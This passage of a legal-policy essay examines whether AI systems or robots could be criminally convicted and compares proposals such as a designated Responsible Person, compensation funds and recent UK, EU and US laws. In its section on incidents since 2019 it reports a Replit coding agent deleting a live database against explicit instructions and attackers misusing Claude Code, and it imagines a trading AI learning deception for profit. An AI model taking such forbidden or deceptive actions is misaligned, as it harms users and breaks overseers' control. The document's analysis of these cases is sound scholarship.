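Hu mentions two further practical benefits. Convicting a robot might help to identify culpable humans, and it might serve as a "self-policing device" for people who interact with robots. An investigation into a robot's crime would presumably examine who trained it and how, and might expose a trainer who had taught it something terrible. But the police can investigate a death without treating the robot as a defendant, and Abbott and Sarch see a danger in searching through developers' affairs for small faults.

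Self-policing is more promising where only a few people shape the robot. A family that stood to lose their household robot would have a reason to watch what it was learning from them. One of a chatbot's millions of users has little influence over it and therefore little reason to police it.

### Censure, revenge and legitimacy

The benefits Hu puts first are that a conviction censures the robot's wrong and eases the emotional harm to its victims, neither of which depends on deterring anyone. Suppose Hu's robot doctor lets a patient die against his wishes, the hospital's insurer pays his family, and the case ends there. The family may feel that the law has treated his death as merely an insured accident. A conviction would declare that the robot had wronged him. Abbott and Sarch accept that such a declaration could reaffirm victims' rights and make victims, and society in general, feel more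 secure.

The law professor Christina Mulligan develops the argument about victims in *Revenge against Robots* (2018). She imagines a society in which a generous fund quickly pays everyone who suffers a road accident, without a lawsuit. An injured pedestrian gets all her money, but the driver walks away and may never think of her again, which is likely to rankle. She lacks satisfaction, by which Mulligan means the restoration of her standing in relation to the person who wronged her. Revenge, an apology or a public judgment can provide it. Taylor Swift, for example, received a symbolic dollar when she won her case against a radio host who had groped her.

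Mulligan argues that when a robot causes harm, victims may need to see the robot itself punished. Her example is a gardening robot that learns new behaviour and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. Other robots of the same kind don't do this, and its makers can't explain why it does. In her view, the robot caused the damage just as a dog causes a bite, and victims can't simply choose to be satisfied by someone else's punishment.

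She doesn't think it matters whether the robot is to blame. If it is as blameworthy as a human, it deserves punishment. If it is more like a rock, it isn't owed any particular treatment, so its moral status is no reason to spare it. This may be enough to justify revenge, but a court that convicts a defendant asserts that it is guilty, which would be false of a rock.

The psychology Mulligan cites is also less helpful than it first appears. One study found that revenge can prolong people's bad feelings, because it keeps them thinking about the offence. In another, revenge satisfied people when the offender recognised that he was suffering because of what he had done. Mulligan admits that a robot may be unable to show such recognition in a way that humans appreciate, and suggests that an authority or the public formally recognise the wrong instead. But if public recognition satisfies victims,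 a court or an inquiry could provide it without convicting a machine.

Lemley and Casey accept that punishing a robot may make the person it harmed feel better, but they think doing so is socially wasteful, like kicking a puppy that can't understand why it is being kicked. They add that punishment could make robots behave worse, because a robot that weighs the costs of its choices accurately will choose badly if courts add punitive sums to the real costs.

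Punishing an AI might also help preserve public respect for the law. Some theorists of corporate crime hold that people respect and obey criminal law less when it ignores their sense of who is to blame. Abbott and Sarch think this may apply even more strongly to robots than to companies, because designers often deliberately make robots seem human. If most people blamed a robot for a death that the courts treated as an accident, they might trust the courts less, even if they were wrong to blame the robot.

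Abbott and Sarch weigh several worries against these benefits. Punishing an AI to placate people who want retaliation would be close to mob justice. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that if a population's demand for blood is unjust, giving in to it may be prudent but is still unjust. People who treat robots harshly might also come to treat each other that way, which is why the robot ethicist Kate Darling has argued for laws protecting robots from cruelty. And convicting an AI could lead people to see it as an actor on a par with a human being, which might encourage claims that it has rights.

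Lewis's point is weaker for an AI than for a human, because giving in to a mob is unjust mainly to the person it wants to hurt, and Abbott and Sarch do not think an AI can suffer that injustice. The remaining risk is that a public used to getting its way against machines will press harder to get its way against people. Mulligan answers Darling with two guesses about psychology: torturing a harmless robot may well damage people's character, but a formal penalty for a robot that has hurt someone might restore the victim's confidence.

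The worry about equality is the hardest to dismiss, because a conviction comforts victims by treating the harm as a wrong that someone committed. Treating it that way also misleadingly suggests that the machine is a person.

### Whether people want AI punished

The arguments from satisfaction and legitimacy both assume that people blame AI and want courts to punish it. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) cite several studies in which participants blamed the AI itself for a harm, though typically less than they blamed a human who had done the same thing. But they found very little research on whether people also want AI punished.

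Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked about punishment directly. They gave 3,315 US residents, whom they found through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, a story about harm in medicine or war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, and either had a human supervisor or was completely autonomous. Participants rated the culprit on a four-point scale, which ran from 0 to 3. The average ratings were:

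| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserving of punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines to a fair degree, though they thought the machines barely knew what they were doing. Participants who read about a machine also rated, from −2 to +2, whether punishing it would work. On average they thought punishment would not achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but that the machine could learn from its wrongs (+0.55). They were also unwilling to let machines hold assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), which the researchers regard as preconditions for civil and criminal liability respectively. A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

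The contradiction that Lima and colleagues see in these answers may be smaller than they suggest. The question about deterrence concerned the machine itself, and participants may have wanted to deter humans or to show that the act was wrong, a possibility the researchers also raise. The averages also don't show that a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all. Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies around the machine, such as its manufacturer, so the survey doesn't show what they would want in a Hard AI Crime, where they would have to accept that no human was guilty.

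People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Ungless and colleagues contrast the survey with a 2004 experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, in which a computer program divided a shared fund unfairly. When participants found out, they gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money had no value to it.

Punishment was also costly in a more recent experiment, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), but evaluators could punish only humans, not the AI. They received 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to take points away from a person who had received advice from an AI or a human.

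Ungless and colleagues list many open questions. Nobody knows whether people would regard deleting a program, or putting it to work for the community, as punishment. Findings about robots may not carry over to software without a body, although Lima and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. It is also unclear whether blaming an AI leaves less blame for its developers.

This last question matters because a company might welcome having its AI blamed in its place. Ungless and colleagues think Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal ruled that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

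The philosopher John Danaher described the opposite danger in 2016. He argued that people look for a culprit to punish whenever they see harm, but that when a robot causes it, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. He called this a "retribution gap". According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, he thought the gap could lead to "moral scapegoating", in which people turn on a human who is not to blame. Convicting the machine might draw their anger away from guilty programmers as well as innocent ones.

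Even overwhelming public demand would not show that courts ought to punish AI. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2020) questions whether retribution is right just because people are retributive by nature. Experiments on behaviour don't show that punishment is right either. *Hiding Behind Machines*, which used punishment as a measure of blame, warns that people can punish without any regard for morality.

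Evidence about attitudes could support a more modest argument. If convictions comforted victims, or if people lost respect for courts that refused to convict machines, a legislature could weigh those effects against the drawbacks of convicting them. But a survey of what people want after reading a short story measures neither effect. To test Mulligan's claim, researchers would have to compare victims who saw a court convict the AI with victims who received compensation and a public acknowledgement of the wrong, and see whether the conviction helped victims more.

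## What the authors would change in the law

### A separate code for robots

Hu would have courts convict robots alongside any guilty humans, but under a separate criminal code. Giannini's review of the scholarship, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports two reasons Hu gives for keeping this code separate from the one for humans.

The first reason is that society may be entitled to expect more of robots than of people. In most American states, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown commits no crime, because he has no legal duty to help. The robot code could make a robot guilty of failing to act even where it had no such duty. The second reason is that robots can do things that humans physically cannot, so they may face moral questions that no human has had to answer.

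The code would contain minimum moral standards that society had chosen collectively, and prosecutors could also charge manufacturers and trainers who failed to prevent a robot from breaking them. According to Giannini, Hu thinks convicting the robot would still not be redundant, because the people would be guilty of something different. If the robot doctor wrongly let a patient die, the robot would be responsible for the death and a careless trainer for failing to prevent it.

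Giannini objects that convicting a robot for an omission when it had no duty to act departs from the principle of culpability. Giannini also asks how the law could punish humans for failing to prevent behaviour that no human could conceive of. A trainer can test a robot properly without imagining a particular act, so the second objection doesn't defeat the duty altogether. But if proper testing would have revealed nothing, the trainer has done nothing wrong, and the robot is the only possible defendant.

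It is also unclear why higher standards for robots require a criminal code. A safety regulation could require every lifeguard robot to attempt a rescue, and a regulator could enforce it against the manufacturer. A criminal code adds the verdict that the robot itself did wrong, so the case for the code depends on how much that verdict is worth.

Giannini lists four sanctions that Hu suggests, each with a human equivalent:

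| Sanction for the robot | Human equivalent |
|---|---|
| Physically destroying it | Death sentence |
| Destroying or rewriting its moral algorithms | Hospital order |
| Preventing anyone from using it | Prison sentence |
| Taking a fine from an insurance fund | Fine |

Rewriting the algorithms would probably do more to prevent further harm than destroying a single robot. The fine is the oddest of the four penalties, because the robot loses nothing and the people who paid into the fund bear the cost. A fine would give those people a reason to be careful only if their premiums rose after a conviction.

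### The costs of a machine defendant

Abbott and Sarch think that putting an AI on trial would be expensive and disruptive, especially because proving a guilty mind would require expert evidence. Even after a conviction, the authorities might be unable to carry out the sentence. For example, an AI that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers, could be very hard to switch off.

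A court can convict only a legal person, so legislators would first have to give AI legal personality. In 2017 a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots as one way to handle civil liability. The suggestion was tentative, but more than 150 experts signed an open letter calling legal personality for robots inappropriate.

Abbott and Sarch agree that an AI should not have all the rights of a human. If AIs could vote, anyone could win an election by creating enough of them. But legal personality need not include every right. Companies can own property, make contracts and commit crimes, but they can't marry or hold public office. A legislature could make an AI a legal person with obligations but no rights.

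Abbott and Sarch worry that any legal rights given to an AI would multiply over time, a tendency called "rights creep". They point to what happened with companies. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis warned in a dissent that companies with too many rights could come to dominate the state. The Supreme Court has since extended those rights considerably. In *Citizens United* (2010) it held that the government may not restrict companies' independent spending on political speech, and in *Hobby Lobby* (2014) it recognised a for-profit company's religious claim.

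*Hobby Lobby* is a less alarming precedent for AI than it looks, because the court reasoned that protecting the company protected the religious freedom of its owners. An AI has no shareholders whose beliefs could be protected in this way. Its owner might still find it useful to claim rights in its name, for instance to stop the police from inspecting it. A trial would also require giving the AI some rights. If nobody may contest the evidence on its behalf, the verdict can hardly have the authority that is supposed to comfort victims.

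Abbott and Sarch also fear that legal personality would encourage people to attribute human qualities to AI. Someone who thinks of a machine as a person may trust it too much and expect it to follow social norms, and vulnerable users could be easier to manipulate. Others might attack or vandalise machines they saw as wrongdoers. People might also feel anxious about their own standing if the law seemed to rank machines alongside them.

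Hu concludes that this worry does not outweigh the benefits of convicting robots. Giannini thinks Hu dismisses it rather quickly. Hu may be right that the additional harm would be small, because talking to chatbots every day gives people stronger reasons to see them as human than an occasional criminal trial would. But the benefits Hu weighs against that harm are also unproven.

The remaining problem is that punishment can harm innocent owners, who lose their AI if a court destroys it for causing unforeseeable harm. Mulligan, who favours punishing robots, concedes that this could be disproportionate if the robot was unique, or expensive compared with the harm it did. Lawyers call this problem "spillover". It already arises with companies, because a fine reduces the value of innocent shareholders' investments.

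Abbott and Sarch do not think harm to innocent people rules out punishing AI, because almost all punishment causes such harm. For example, children suffer when a parent goes to prison. Courts could reduce the harm by ordering an AI's owner to reprogram it instead of destroying it. Legislators could also require anyone who operates an AI to pay in advance into a fund that would cover any criminal penalty.

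This is in tension with their case for deterrence, which depends on the people around an AI losing something when a court punishes it. The more a fund or a mild sentence protects those people, the less reason they have to take extra care.

### A person who answers for the AI

Abbott and Sarch would rather change the law for people. They first propose an "AI Abuse Act", analogous to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. It would criminalise malicious or reckless uses of AI, and might also criminalise developers' failure to design, test, train, deploy or monitor their systems responsibly. They admit that this would do little about Hard AI Crimes, because it applies only to people who have behaved badly.

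For those cases Abbott and Sarch propose a Responsible Person, a human or company designated in advance to answer for an AI. Under one arrangement, anyone who made or used an AI would have to register a Responsible Person, perhaps with a federal agency, and operating an AI without one would be an offence similar to driving without a licence. American securities law similarly requires senior executives to vouch personally for certain company filings. Abbott and Sarch would require a company to name an executive so that it couldn't pick a junior employee to take the blame.

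Everyone would have to register every AI, however trivial, because nobody can tell in advance which systems will cause unforeseeable harm. Abbott and Sarch think the burden of registration might outweigh its benefits, and they suggest a default rule instead. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would be the manufacturer or supplier. For anything else, it would be the owner, or the developer if the AI had no owner, or the user if nobody could identify the developer. If one AI created another, the owner of the first could be responsible for the second.

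The people involved with a non-commercial AI could agree on a different arrangement, but the supplier of a commercial one could not pass its responsibility on to consumers. A company could be the Responsible Person, so a developer might set one up with almost no money to take the blame. Abbott and Sarch answer that courts can already look behind companies that exist only to avoid liability.

The default rule seems workable for a car or a household robot but is harder to apply to an agent that one company builds on another company's language model and a third company adapts for its own staff. All three are commercial suppliers of a sort, and the rule doesn't determine which of them should be responsible for the agent.

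Abbott and Sarch prefer to give the person named as an AI's Responsible Person statutory duties to supervise it, and to make it a crime to breach them negligently or recklessly. They also consider strict liability, under which the Responsible Person would be guilty whenever the AI committed a Hard AI Crime, however careful he had been. Society could demand this to be sure that someone was keeping serious risks as low as possible, and it would be easier to defend if the penalty were only a fine.

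But they have "serious reservations" about it. They think strict criminal liability for people can be justified only as a last resort, if at all, as with unusually dangerous activities. Using AI may be safer than not using it, and they expected this to be true of self-driving cars. Earlier in the article, they reject strict criminal liability for developers outright because it punishes the innocent.

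### The Responsible Person and the Harvard shopper

In the case of the Harvard Automated Shopper, Harvard bought the software, so under the default rule the Responsible Person would be the company that made or sold it. Suppose the law required that company to test the shopper and monitor its purchases. If the company never looked at what the shopper was buying, a prosecutor could charge it with neglecting its duty, and someone would be guilty in a case where otherwise nobody was.

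This improves on existing law because legislators wouldn't have to foresee that a shopping program might buy radioactive material. They could require a human to approve any purchase from an unfamiliar seller, and that rule would probably have saved the students. A specific duty can also require more care than a court would otherwise consider reasonable.

But suppose the company met every duty and the students still died, perhaps because the seller had disguised the material as ordinary laboratory supplies. Then neither the company nor anyone else has been negligent. Only strict liability would produce a conviction, and it would punish a company that had done everything the law required. So Abbott and Sarch's preferred version of the Responsible Person reduces the number of Hard AI Crimes but provides nobody to convict for those that remain.

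Abbott and Sarch claim that convicting the Responsible Person would achieve much of the expressive benefit of convicting the AI. That is plausible when the Responsible Person has neglected a duty, although the conviction would condemn the neglect and not any deaths the AI caused. If the Responsible Person had not neglected a duty, there would be no conviction and therefore no expressive benefit.

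Hu's proposal would not help the students' families either. Nothing in the example suggests that the shopper makes moral decisions or can explain them, so it doesn't appear to be a smart robot in Hu's sense, and Hu would have no more basis for convicting it than Abbott and Sarch do. A more sophisticated agent might qualify if it knew the material was dangerous and could discuss whether buying it was right.

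Other scholars have tried to close the gap by extending human liability further. Giannini describes a proposal by Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor to punish people who use an AI knowing that it might commit crimes, even if they did not foresee which ones. This would cover the artists behind Random Darknet Shopper, who knew that their program could make illegal purchases, but not a university that bought software for ordering textbooks and had no reason to suspect that it might commit crimes.

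Nora Osmani, whose work Giannini also discusses, would make the big technology companies that profit from AI strictly liable for "public welfare offences". These are minor crimes, usually punished with modest fines, that courts developed to deal with the dangers of the industrial revolution. Strict liability is more acceptable for these offences because they carry little stigma, but that also means a conviction would do little to condemn something as serious as the deaths of several students.

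### Paying victims without finding a culprit

Civil law can compensate the families without declaring anyone a criminal. Abbott and Sarch point out that American civil law had gaps in 2019. A negligence claim usually requires carelessness. Product liability may not cover software or services, and it may require a defect that is hard to prove in a complex AI. A contract normally protects only its parties, and the students had no contract with the shopper's makers.

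One solution is to make the Responsible Person liable in civil law only. Abbott and Sarch rightly find strict liability less troubling here. An order to pay compensation doesn't brand a careful company as a criminal, and the company can insure against it and include the cost in its prices.

The other solution is a compensation fund. Abbott and Sarch suggest paying for it with a tax on the owners, developers or users of AI, or of certain types of AI. A similar tax on vaccines in the United States pays for the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which compensates people injured by a covered vaccine without requiring them to prove fault. The reasoning is that vaccines benefit almost everyone but in rare cases cause serious harm. Abbott and Sarch also mention the Price-Anderson Act, which provides a pool of money for victims of nuclear accidents regardless of who was to blame. They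 say the tax on AI would be small relative to the technology's financial benefits, but they offer no estimate.

Abbott and Sarch describe this fund as one for victims of Hard AI Crime. To decide whether a victim qualified, officials would have to determine whether the AI had done something that would be a crime if a person did it. For many offences, they would have to ask whether the AI acted purposely or knowingly, which is the expensive inquiry the fund was supposed to avoid. It would be simpler to cover serious injuries from AI whether or not they resembled crimes.

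A fund can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because a developer who pays the same tax whatever happens gains nothing from making a safer system. Strict civil liability doesn't have this weakness, but it fails when the Responsible Person is bankrupt or nobody can find one. Abbott and Sarch allow for using the fund only when there is no suitable Responsible Person, and that combination seems better than either measure alone.

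### Incidents since 2019

Abbott and Sarch were cautious partly because there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes. They accepted that the balance could change if such crimes became common. Two well-known incidents from 2025 show why clear examples are hard to find.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. A person who did this on purpose could be prosecuted for damaging a computer system. The case resembles a Hard AI Crime in that nobody at Replit wanted the deletion. However, Replit's chief executive called it unacceptable, and the company moved to separate its agent's development databases from live ones, which suggests that an ordinary precaution had been missing. This fits Abbott and Sarch's description of small human lapses that do not amount to a crime. But Lemkin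 recovered the data, so the harm was too slight to make a strong argument for a new kind of defendant.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. The AI did most of the work with little supervision. The harm was more serious, but the attackers were plainly guilty, so Abbott and Sarch would treat the difficulty of catching them as an enforcement problem.

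A trading system that drifts into market manipulation could come closer to a Hard AI Crime. *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024) lists this among the harms that can result from using AI in good faith, along with a chatbot that slanders someone and a self-driving car that fails to recognise a sled crossing a motorway. The other two look like malfunctions. But a trading system that learned to mislead other traders because it was profitable would be using deception as a means to its goal, which Abbott and Sarch's tests might count as purpose.

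### What lawmakers have chosen

British legislators have adopted something close to a Responsible Person for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for that driving. If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company or order it to put things right. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the offence is more serious if this leads to death or serious injury. The Act therefore reserves criminal punishment for human misconduct. If the company is honest and its car kills someone in a way that nobody could have foreseen, prosecutors cannot convict anyone under the Act.

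California has changed only its civil law. Since January 2026, under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as the makers of the Harvard shopper would.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. They must still show a defect, but a court may presume one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This addresses two of the gaps that Abbott and Sarch identified in 2019. However, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge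 of the time. The most unforeseeable harms, which give rise to Hard AI Crimes, may therefore go uncompensated.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, the first step towards Hu's code. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and make their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause. A legislature can repeal such a law, but until it does, courts in that state cannot try an AI as a legal person.

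The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, asked its crime committee to draft a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability by the end of 2025. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez wrote their paper to help the committee. They advised that AI systems are not suitable for punishment, because they cannot see themselves as morally responsible or understand retribution. They also saw no present need for new forms of legal personality.

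Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez are mainly concerned with what they call the "negligence dilemma". Anyone who deploys an AI can foresee that it might cause harm, but not how. If the law excuses these people because the AI acted on its own, nobody is responsible. If it blames them for everything the AI does, they effectively face strict liability. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject the first option by comparing the developer to a zoo director who lets a tiger out of its cage and then pleads that tigers are uncontrollable. They reject the second as disproportionate, since society benefits from AI.

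The tiger is a poor comparison for a careful developer, because nobody has a good reason to release a tiger into the street. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez make a more useful practical suggestion, that states could limit criminal liability to people who fall short of state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures to control the risks. They also suggest that states could recognise a "socially acceptable risk", for which nobody would be criminally liable. Their example is a useful chatbot that produces false and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses. The person it defames might still have a civil claim, but the criminal law would treat the falsehood as an accident.
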